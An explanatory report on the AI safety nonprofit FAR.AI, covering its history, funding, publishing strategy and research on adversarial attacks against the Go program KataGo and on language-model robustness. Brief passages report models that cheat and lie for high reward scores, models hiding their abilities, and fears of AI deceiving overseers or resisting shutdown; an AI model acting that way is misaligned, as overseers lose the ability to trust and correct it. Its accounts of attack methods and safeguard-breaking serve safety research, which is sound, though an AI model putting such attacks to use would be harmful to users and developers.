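# FAR.AI's strategy of academic publishing and Alignment Workshops for machine learning researchers

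## What is FAR.AI, and what was it founded to do?

FAR.AI is a California nonprofit that researches the safety of artificial intelligence and tries to draw other machine learning researchers into the same work. Four early-career researchers, including Adam Gleave, now its chief executive, launched it in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Its staff submit papers to the big machine learning conferences. They also run a coworking space in Berkeley, give grants, and host the Alignment Workshop, a series of meetings where academics and company researchers hear about open problems in AI safety.

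FAR.AI is unusual among AI safety organisations mainly for its audience. It tries to reach machine learning researchers who have never worked on safety, through the venues where they already publish and meet. Many of its peers write first for specialist online forums, which have a much smaller audience that mostly already thinks AI safety is a serious problem.

### Alignment, and the two places people publish it

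Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The trouble starts in training. Engineers can't write "be honest and helpful" as a formula, so they train on a stand-in that they can measure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique central to ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and they then adjust the chatbot until it scores well on those predictions. Usually a high score and a good answer coincide. Where they come apart, training favours the score. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that increasingly cheat and lie for high scores, and that sometimes learn from penalties to cheat more cleverly. (Paul Christiano co-invented the technique.)

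People in the field disagree about how much is at stake. In August 2026, NDTV Profit's report *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* described AI safety as a coalition of camps in which some researchers ask only whether models do what they are supposed to do, while others fear systems that deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. Critics elsewhere call the second worry a distraction from present harms. FAR.AI's founders plainly shared that worry and gave reducing existential risk as their aim. But FAR.AI's approach depends a good deal on the fact that a conference reviewer doesn't have to share the worry to judge a paper showing that a champion-level Go program has a blind spot.

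Academic machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. There are also journals, such as TMLR, but in this field a conference paper counts for at least as much. Authors remove their names from a paper and submit it by a fixed deadline. Several other researchers, also anonymous, score it for soundness, novelty and clarity. The authors respond to the criticisms, a more senior researcher weighs the exchange, and the conference accepts roughly a quarter to a third of submissions. At NeurIPS, papers are typically due in May, decisions come in September, and authors present in December. Authors whose paper is rejected revise it and try the next conference, so a year can easily go by. Most post a preprint online in the meantime, so the delay affects when they get formal credit more than when people can read the work. Universities look closely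 at these acceptances when they hire professors.

Alignment research is also published on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site with restricted membership. An author there can finish a post and publish it the same afternoon. Comments arrive within hours, often from people who know the subject very well. Posts don't need to include experiments or build on an existing literature, so the forums suit half-formed arguments about systems that don't exist yet. But a post does almost nothing for an academic career. Hiring committees rarely know how to judge one, and a professor with no prior interest in alignment will probably never see it.

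### The founding

FAR.AI announced itself, under the name Fund for Alignment Research, in a hiring notice on the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. The notice listed its four leaders. Ethan Perez had just finished a doctorate at New York University, Gleave and Scott Emmons were doctoral candidates at UC Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was a doctoral candidate at Columbia.

They wrote that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution or hiring pipeline through which to get them. A doctoral student with a good idea and some grant money, for example, has no payroll to put an engineer on. Some talented people also wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to get started in the field. The Fund would recruit, train and manage engineers to work on researchers' projects.

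The founders compared their model to that of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that already supported many of the same researchers. BERI offered "operations as a service", mostly by hiring people whom a partner had asked for, while the Fund offered "a technical team as a service" with its own staff. The Fund also planned to be more selective than BERI, favouring the agendas its founders thought most promising if demand exceeded the team's time.

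Research engineers could expect contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour. The researchers they helped would pay nothing at first, since general donations covered the cost. Freelance communicators would get either co-authorship or an acknowledgement. The early work included training language models on written feedback and attacking KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player.

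At the start, the Fund's customers were mostly its founders. The notice lists the agendas of Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi as the current focus, plus a trial with the labs of two professors, David Krueger at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $425,800 to a Fund for Alignment Research "led by Ethan Perez", who planned to hire and supervise four engineers. When Open Philanthropy later added $463,693 for Perez's projects, it dated the earlier support to October 2021, nine months before the public launch. The Fund seems to have begun as a way for Perez to employ a small team, which his colleagues then expanded into a service.

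According to *We are committed to transparency*, its page of accounts and policies, FAR.AI incorporated as a research nonprofit in October 2022. Until then, it had no separate legal existence and operated as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that sponsors others in this way.

### From a service to an institution

By December 2023 the organisation had a new name and was describing itself differently. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) called it an "AI safety research incubator and accelerator". Incubation meant giving an early research agenda people, computing power and management until it could grow or was dropped. FAR.AI reported 12 full-time staff and 13 academic papers. Its work had three parts: research, a coworking space (FAR.Labs, with about 40 members), and field-building, which means bringing more people, money or institutions into a research field.

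FAR.AI's rationale had also changed. The 2022 notice was about researchers who lacked a team, while the later mission statement in *FAR AI, Inc*, a Charity Navigator profile that the nonprofit manages itself, focused on research agendas "too resource-intensive for academia but not yet ready for commercialization by industry". FAR.AI planned to try several such agendas and scale up the ones that showed promise. It now did most of its research in-house, alongside some outside collaborations. So academics mostly met FAR.AI as co-authors or guests at its events, and less often as clients borrowing its engineers, as it had originally offered.

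Leadership had also narrowed to Gleave and Karl Berzins, then chief operating officer and now president. Perez was still connected to FAR.AI through a $645,750 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for alignment projects by independent researchers whom he would mentor.

*FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports that FAR.AI released 12 more papers that year and held Alignment Workshops in Vienna and the Bay Area. FAR.AI had also become the legal sponsor of the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, much as another charity had once sponsored FAR.AI. The workshops kept growing. According to Gleave (2025) in *AI in 2025*, over 300 people attended the December 2025 workshop in San Diego, the largest so far.

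FAR.AI then planned a much bigger expansion. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported more than $30 million in commitments made during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also planned to start a technical governance team, take on at least 20 fellows annually, and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. By 2026 FAR.AI described itself as an "AI security research and adoption non-profit", where adoption means that companies and governments put its methods to use. That description no longer includes the word "alignment", which gave the Fund its name, though the workshops still use it in their name.

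### The money

Paper counts and attendance figures come from FAR.AI, but its finances are easier to check. Its 2024 Form 990, the annual return that American charities file, is on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, and the spending total matches the audited accounts. Income and spending both roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024, with income rising from $8.1 million to $24.3 million and spending from $2.8 million to $8.6 million. The return lists 22 employees for 2024, but that number isn't comparable with the previous year's 12 because it includes at least one director of a sponsored project.

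| FAR.AI's spending in 2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2.96 million | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1.96 million | 23% |
| Grants to others for research | $1.46 million | 17% |
| Coworking space | $1.14 million | 13% |
| Management and administration | $1.09 million | 13% |

For every dollar that went on its own research, then, FAR.AI spent about 66 cents on getting people into rooms together. Convening is a large part of what the organisation does, and its biggest funder pays for it on purpose. Under Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, a grant of April 2024, FAR.AI got $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach. A year later came $6.65 million, also over two years, which Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records. (Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving.)

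FAR.AI's income exceeded its spending by $15.7 million in 2024, but much of the difference was probably money it could not spend on itself. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2024 for FAR.AI to pass on to other researchers, and the donor-restricted funds FAR.AI held rose by $13.4 million that year. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, the recipients are academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. Some academics may therefore know FAR.AI as a funder as well as a co-author or host, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a workshop.

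The 2026 announcement lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum supports, as funders. FAR.AI called this group diverse, though the dollar amounts seem rather lopsided. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, plus $719,000 in matching money. It also lists a $29 million grant to FAR.AI in September 2025. That entry doesn't name a funder, but its title follows the pattern of Open Philanthropy's other grants. If Open Philanthropy did make the grant, its commitments in 2025 came to nearly $36 million, including the $6.65 million for events. That is more than the "over $30 million" that FAR.AI announced from all its funders.

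Tax filings alone wouldn't show this, because the two largest funders they list host donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor directs gifts while the host's name goes on the return. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a tally of grants from funders' returns, lists $14.6 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $10.8 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave FAR.AI exactly $625,000 in 2022, the same amount as in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, which hints that Open Philanthropy was the donor behind that grant.

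Dependence on the AI companies themselves appears to be a smaller concern. FAR.AI caps income from for-profit developers, and from charities acting for them, at 10% of its annual revenue. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, a copy of ProPublica's nonprofit data, shows that fees for services made up 1.8% of revenue in 2024. Even if developers had paid all of those fees, FAR.AI would have been far below its limit.

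FAR.AI's growth is good evidence that one large funder believes in the strategy. Whether the funder is right depends on whether academics who wrote papers with FAR.AI, or came to its workshops, changed what they work on because of it. This is hard to judge because of selection effects. A professor who spends two days at an alignment meeting may already have been moving towards the subject, so her next alignment paper proves little without some idea of what she would have written had she stayed at home. There is also a question about the choice of audience. When researchers take alignment to peer-reviewed conferences and describe it in terms a sceptical reviewer will accept, what do they gain over colleagues who write for alignment forums, and what do they have to leave out?

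## How does FAR.AI choose a project and bring it to publication?

In the original 2022 model, outside researchers, whom the Fund for Alignment Research called partners, came up with the ideas and led the projects. A partner needed a track record in AI safety and an agenda already under way. The Fund supplied an engineer or research assistant and could later add a communications specialist to help present the results. According to *Operations Manager*, a July 2022 job advert, the Fund had six full-time equivalent staff working with four core partners and thought it could grow at least tenfold. Its arrangement with the charity sponsoring it didn't allow direct hires, so it could only take people on as contractors.

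The Fund for Alignment Research already had a team in place, while BERI hired people on request. The Fund's approach was more helpful to a professor who had never recruited or managed an engineer, though it gave her less control over when her project got staff. The Fund also worked mainly with individual researchers, while BERI worked mainly with whole labs. The Fund planned to eventually charge heavy users at cost, and they could pay from an existing grant or get the Fund's help raising the money.

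The Fund picked its first partners because it liked their research and because their different needs made them useful for trying out the service. But most of them were its own founders, so picking them wasn't much of a test of its judgement.

### Which agendas qualify

Gleave defended the model by pointing to a gap in the field. He saw organisations pursuing a few agendas at scale, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback and interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. There were also many very different ideas that each had only one to three people working on them. The large organisations had good reasons to stick to their own agendas, so a valuable idea could stay small simply because no institution would staff it.

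This argument holds only if good ideas stay small for lack of staff. Some agendas are small because several competent people looked at them and decided not to pursue them. It is hard to tell the two apart beforehand, so FAR.AI tries an idea for a while to see whether it is promising. That is sensible if the trials take little time and money and FAR.AI actually stops the projects that don't work out.

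By December 2023 FAR.AI had a rule for choosing projects. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, it chose research agendas that were too large for an individual academic or independent researcher and didn't match the interests of for-profit companies. The Inverse Scaling Prize fits this rule. It was an open competition to find tasks at which language models get worse as they get bigger, and the organisers chose 11 tasks from 99 submissions. A doctoral student would struggle to run such a competition alone, and a company that sells ever-larger models has no obvious reason to pay for it.

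The Future of Life Institute (2023), in *FAR AI, Inc.*, gave a looser version of the rule when it recorded a grant of $1,858,000 for general support, describing FAR.AI's projects as *either* too large for academia *or* overlooked by companies. This version would let FAR.AI take on an expensive project that companies would gladly do themselves, or an unprofitable one that academics could easily do, whereas joining the two conditions with "and" excludes both. FAR.AI's current wording, in *Research*, keeps the "and" but says that its directions "may be" too large for academia and are "often" overlooked by companies, which weakens both conditions.

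### Moving the work in-house

Gleave had said early on that the Fund might eventually employ some or all of its research leads. This had largely happened by December 2023, when FAR.AI had five technical staff and three people in operations. It had also built its own computing cluster, codenamed flamingo, for staff and partner organisations. University researchers often have to queue for shared machines, so a cluster with engineers who know how to use it gives them a good reason to collaborate.

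Today a new idea mostly has to come from FAR.AI's staff or someone about to join them. In *Research Engineer*, a job advert from 2026, FAR.AI invites senior researchers with "a strong vision" to pitch new directions. FAR.AI has also advertised on Jobera, a job board, for a research lead to set an agenda and build a team to carry it out, at $170,000 to $270,000 a year. FAR.AI also encourages its engineers to propose directions, according to Simplify's *Research Engineer*, and credits them as authors on papers. At least some staff work in small teams that FAR.AI calls pods. One pod, described in the staff profile *Jason Koeller*, develops safety methods that use a model's internal workings.

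This makes research faster and more coherent. But a professor with her own research agenda now has to persuade FAR.AI's staff to collaborate, win a grant, or leave her post to join them.

FAR.AI now describes its process as a pipeline in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. It starts with in-house research on new solutions, then uses workshops and grants to "build a broader research field around our initial ideas". FAR.AI takes the best ideas from that field and builds prototypes at close to the scale of the leading models. Finally, it tries to get developers and governments to use them. Academics come in at the second stage, after FAR.AI has had the initial ideas, which reverses the 2022 arrangement.

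### From preprint to proceedings

The Go project, one of the Fund's first, led to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo by getting it to make serious blunders. The eleven authors came from MIT, UC Berkeley, FAR.AI and McGill University. They posted the first preprint on 1 November 2022, revised it three times, the last on 13 July 2023, and presented the work at ICML later that month.

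In between, it won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a big conference, with lighter review, and researchers often use them to get early comments before submitting a paper to a main conference. At ICML it was an oral paper, a distinction for the top 10% of accepted papers, according to Gleave's CV. FAR.AI published a plain-language account on its site the day after the final revision.

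The paper took about nine months to go from preprint to conference, and the authors kept working on it during that time. FAR.AI's page for the paper still shows an earlier citation, which lists nine authors and describes the Go programs as "professional-level" in the title. The proceedings version lists eleven authors and describes the programs as "superhuman". It isn't clear whether reviewers pushed for any of these changes.

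Two later projects also appeared elsewhere before reaching a main conference. A follow-up on defending Go programs appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024 and then at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in 2025. A study of how bad training data corrupts language models came out as a preprint in 2024 and also appeared at AAAI in 2025.

FAR.AI doesn't put everything through this process. Its tests of commercial models go out of date quickly, and it publishes many of them itself. Its *News* page has a May 2026 report on breaking the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a July leaderboard comparing the safeguards of four leading models, and a November report on Kimi K3.1 Pro. A conference decision on any of these could arrive after the developer had replaced the model. FAR.AI also delivers results privately to the AI companies and government safety institutes it does testing for. Peer-reviewed papers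 may not be the main outlet for the fastest-growing part of its research.

### What FAR.AI expanded and what it dropped

In late 2023, FAR.AI had three research areas. The first was robustness, or whether a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. Another was value alignment, mostly better ways to train models on human feedback. The last was model evaluation, which included interpretability. The *Research* page now has two agendas, "AI Security & Red-Teaming" and "Deception". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does.)

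Robustness has become a larger share of FAR.AI's publications. FAR.AI classes two of the 16 items on its publication list from 2022 and 2023 under robustness, compared with 13 of the 43 since. The robustness work spread from Go to language models, then to the layers of filters that companies put around those models. According to *Kellin Pelrine*, a profile of the researcher who leads FAR.AI's technical work, the red-teaming effort has become a Frontier Safety Division and is expanding into broader evaluations and safeguards.

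Deception is a newer research agenda. A June 2025 paper on training models against lie detectors led to a follow-up on larger models a year later. FAR.AI also released work on models that hide their abilities, held a workshop for about 25 researchers in February 2026, and in November published a dataset for testing deception detectors.

FAR.AI's work on training with human feedback declined after 2023. Seven of the 16 items from 2022 and 2023 are tagged "Feedback & Preference Training", compared with only two of the 43 since then. Three of the seven were about training language models on written comments instead of simple ratings, which was one of the Fund's first successes. The list has nothing on that method after March 2023. Other ideas got one paper each, such as using image-and-text models to score a robot's or game player's behaviour from a written description.

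Interpretability accounts for 14 of the 37 items from 2024 and 2025, more than any other category, but it is no longer a separate agenda. FAR.AI now presents it mainly as a way to detect deception.

Gleave's argument depends on FAR.AI stopping some projects, and it does. It doesn't appear to publish its reasons for stopping them or the result that would lead it to scale a project up. Some of the changes may have had more to do with staffing than with results. For example, Perez's agenda included language feedback, and that line of papers ended around the time he stopped being one of FAR.AI's leaders. Without a record of what FAR.AI expected from each trial, an outsider can't tell whether an idea failed or its main supporter left.

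Red-teaming, the agenda that grew most, also fits the selection rule poorly, because AI companies plainly care about it. *Adam Gleave*, an author biography in AI Frontiers, states that FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and for governments, including the EU's AI Office, after release. FAR.AI says its findings led to stronger safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The leaderboard does seem to me to fit the rule, because companies want private tests of their own products, but none would pay for a public ranking in which its own model might come last. Reading the rule this way makes it much weaker, though, because it then covers work that companies want done but wouldn't do in public.

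FAR.AI has spun out one organisation, the Safe AI Forum, which it used to sponsor. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI develop the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023, then founded the Forum to run the series. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a FAR.AI page about the dialogues, dates the Forum's departure to the second half of 2024. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) announced that the transfer was complete and that Gleave had joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. The Forum is a success for incubation in the ordinary sense, but it works on international cooperation. FAR.AI doesn't yet seem to have scaled up a small research agenda until it could stand alone.

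### Desks, seminars and grants

FAR.AI also helps people whose projects it doesn't run. Its coworking space, FAR.Labs, opened in March 2023 and gives members desks, meeting rooms, and catered lunch and dinner. According to *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover running costs. The space also hosts talks and workshops, and in 2023 it held a weekly FAR Seminar with speakers from FAR.AI, Oxford University, and research groups such as AI Impacts and Rethink Priorities.

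Most people who use FAR.Labs already work in AI safety. In 2023, its members came mainly from four anchor organisations, and its tenants included AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. A visiting academic could meet many useful people there. But anyone willing to spend a month in an AI safety office is already fairly interested in the subject, so the space probably helps existing researchers more than it wins over new ones.

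The grant programme is closer to what the Fund offered in 2022, because the recipient keeps both the agenda and the university post. FAR.AI pays for it out of Open Philanthropy's $12 million. *Grantmaking* has four grants:

| Recipient | University | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Tomlin | UC Berkeley | Explaining the decisions of superhuman AI, for example in chess and Go |
| Wenbo Guo | UC Santa Barbara | Automated attacks that test language models during and after training |
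| Ashwinee Panda | University of Maryland | Protecting alignment against jailbreaks and harmful retraining |
| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich | Failures in superhuman systems, including bad training data and hidden instructions |

These topics are very close to FAR.AI's own. Each has some counterpart in its work on Go or on attacks against language models, which fits the plan to build a field around its initial ideas. So the grants do little for the long tail of agendas Gleave was worried about, which were supposed to be unlike anyone else's.

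FAR.AI doesn't disclose the size of each grant. It relies on nominations because it lacks the staff to assess more candidates, which favours academics already known in the safety field. FAR.AI has promised public calls for proposals "soon", but in October 2026, more than two years after the $12 million arrived, *Programs* still included that promise and listed the same four grants.

### Papers, venues and professors

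FAR.AI's list, *All Publications*, had 59 items on 25 October 2026, the most recent from 18 February. It omits authors and venues, so the rest of the count below covers only items that Gleave co-wrote, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Adam Gleave*. For items up to 2024, the authors and venues come from his CV and from *Pelrine, Kellin*, a page on ML Anthology, which indexes machine learning papers.

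An item counts towards the year FAR.AI gives it, even if a conference accepted it later. "Main conference" means the full proceedings of a conference such as ICML, ICLR or AAAI and excludes workshops.

| Year on the list | All items | Co-written by Gleave | Of Gleave's, at a main conference | Of Gleave's, with a professor as co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
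| 2024 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | 25 | 10 | not counted | not counted |
| 2026, to 18 February | 6 | 5 | not counted | not counted |
| Total | 59 | 24 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Four of nine is a respectable rate, and probably a low estimate, because a 2024 CV omits papers accepted later. Of the other five, two were workshop papers and three had appeared only as preprints. The sample also leaves out the language model work that Perez and others led, some of which did well. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) was published at ICML.

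Still, FAR.AI's December 2023 claim to have published 13 papers in top peer-reviewed venues looks somewhat overstated. The list has only 15 items from before then, and Gleave's CV describes one of them, a software package for learning from demonstrations, as only a preprint.

The jump to 25 items in 2025 is also somewhat inflated. FAR.AI counts a blog post, a discussion paper with Singapore's cyber security agency, a consensus statement from a conference, and papers to which it contributed a small part. One 2025 item, on the risks of models that anyone can download, lists Pelrine twelfth among 22 authors.

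Four of the nine papers have a professor as a co-author. If doctoral students also count as university co-authors, the total rises to as many as eight, but some of those students also worked at FAR.AI. Pelrine, for instance, worked there while he was a doctoral student at McGill.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley is the only professor who co-wrote more than one of the nine papers. He supervised Gleave's doctorate and was a leading figure in alignment long before FAR.AI existed. The two other established alignment professors from the 2022 trials, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote none of the nine. Krueger wrote two workshop papers with Gleave in 2022, but FAR.AI doesn't list either. One of them, on flaws in learned reward functions, may well have come out of the trial with Krueger's lab, because its first author was Lev McKinney, whom Gleave's CV describes as a FAR.AI research engineer.

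That leaves three professors who might count as newcomers. Sergey Levine, a robotics and reinforcement learning specialist at Berkeley, co-wrote the Go paper, but he had worked with Gleave on an earlier version of the same kind of attack in 2020. Alessandro Abate of Oxford co-wrote a 2024 paper on comparing reward functions, whose first author, Joar Skalse, was a former student of Gleave's. Pierre-Luc Bacon of the University of Montreal co-wrote a workshop paper on whether larger language models are harder to attack. Abate and Bacon are the better candidates, though Abate, at least, seems to have come through Gleave's existing network.

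Pelrine's papers for FAR.AI seem to be separate from his work with his doctoral supervisors. Schmidt Sciences' *Kellin Pelrine* names the supervisors as Reihaneh Rabbany and Jean-François Godbout, and much of his work with them was on online misinformation. ML Anthology has 18 entries for him. Five are for papers on FAR.AI's list, and neither supervisor is an author on any of them. FAR.AI doesn't list the other 13, and Rabbany is an author on all of them.

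## What did its papers find, and how did they restate alignment problems?

FAR.AI's best-known papers deal with a Go program, a collection of trick questions and a puzzle about pushing boxes. None of these is dangerous, but the researchers were worried about far more capable systems, and they looked for versions of those worries that they could test on existing models and that a sceptical reviewer could check. Most of the results hold up well, but they answer narrower questions than the ones people in alignment started with.

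### The worry behind the Go papers

Gleave made the alignment case for this work in the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. FAR.AI dated the essay 5 March 2023, four months after the first Go preprint, and it also appeared on LessWrong. Parts of the argument are older. In 2019, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger both wrote online about training systems to behave acceptably in the worst case.

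Gleave starts from the premise that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to help. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is the model that predicts people's preferences. If that model has a blind spot, training the main system tends to produce answers that exploit it. The helper can therefore fail even without an outside attacker, because the training itself acts as an attack.

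*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five families of alignment plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. It rates human feedback as high risk, along with "scalable oversight", in which AI helps human judges assess tasks that are too hard for them to assess alone. It rates training a system to imitate people as low to medium risk, but such a system would only reach around human ability. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. Gleave was less worried about blind spots in the main system, since a well-aligned system might be able to fix its own.

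Blind spots could be a symptom of incompetence that will go away as AI improves, and Go is a good place to test this. KataGo is far better than any human, it learned by playing against opponents who were trying to beat it, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They could then replace a broad worry about helpers with a question that has a numerical answer: how often can an opponent trained with little compute beat KataGo?

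### Beating KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and the search explores possible continuations before the program picks a move. Each search uses a set number of "visits", roughly the number of positions examined per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

Go programs usually learn by playing themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their program, the adversary, play a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not read the network's weights.

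The adversary began as a random network, so it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent and learned slowly. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

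They repeated the attack on the patched KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chances is above 99%, and it often collapses just one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It won at these rates against KataGo without the patch:

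| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only because it has learned to exploit one mistake that KataGo makes.

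People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. David Wu, KataGo's creator, confirmed both weaknesses independently of FAR.AI, and other Go players have used the ring attack to beat several top programs.

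The Go result is strong evidence that enough skill does not remove blind spots by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Trying to fix it

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions that featured the ring attack. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 visits. But the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version.

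In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, later published at AAAI), Tseng, McLean and colleagues asked whether any natural defence would hold up against an attacker who adapts. They started with Wu's approach, which by then had run for much longer. A retrained adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even at 65,536 visits. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture.

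Over nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. This made KataGo harder to beat but left it vulnerable. The final KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, despite having used about a quarter as much computing. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

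The last idea Tseng and colleagues tested came partly from a LessWrong comment by KataGo's developer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. The developer suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but still lost 78% of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the sole cause of the weakness.

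Every defence handled the attacks it had trained on but failed against new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, which a beginner can learn to spot after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible but would need significant design changes. One obstacle is the computing needed to find attacks, which in their arms race was 18 times what it took to learn to defend against them. A defender who wants a large and varied set of attacks therefore needs a more efficient way to generate them.

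The Go papers leave out much of the original worry. In Gleave's essay, the danger is that training pushes the main system to exploit the helper that scores it, but the adversary in Go is a separate program that researchers built to win. The experiment shows that a very capable system can have exploitable weaknesses and that a fairly simple training process can find them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would find such weaknesses in a helper, or what a misaligned system would do after finding them.

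The essay also expressed the most enthusiasm for "fault-tolerant alignment", or designs that still work when some of their AI components can be fooled, such as using several independent checks and keeping the main system from learning how they work. Gleave thought this was neglected and plausibly tractable, while he called robustness a crowded field that had made only modest progress. The Go papers are nonetheless about robustness, perhaps partly because reviewers could compare them with benchmarks and a decade of literature, which fault-tolerant alignment lacked.

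### Do larger language models become harder to attack?

The essay also called for scaling laws for robustness, which are curves that show how a model's resistance to attack changes as its size, data or computing power grows. Researchers had such curves for capability but not for robustness. If capability rises faster than robustness, the gap between what AI can do and what people can safely trust it to do will widen.

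Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on two families of language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which ICML published in 2025. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Most of the tests were simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. An automated attack added text to the end of each input, and the researchers counted how many of the model's correct answers became wrong.

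They deliberately chose easy tasks. A tiny model can't hold a sensible conversation, so comparing its failures as a chatbot with a large model's would confuse vulnerability to attack with lack of ability. However, even the smallest model could classify spam with 98% accuracy before an attack.

Among models without safety training, larger ones were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size seemed to make no difference.

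Adversarial training, in which researchers repeatedly attack a model, add the attacked inputs to its training data, and retrain it, helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total, because each example takes more computation to process.

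These defences also had limits that look a lot like the ones in Go. The larger models kept most of their protection when the attack text moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, but no model kept much when it moved to the beginning.

The most interesting result is that, at every model size studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computing, but the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. If that trend continued far enough, attacking a large, well-trained model would eventually take more computing than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a conditional. Their main illustration uses one task, spam, and one family of models, so it is weak evidence for optimism about future systems.

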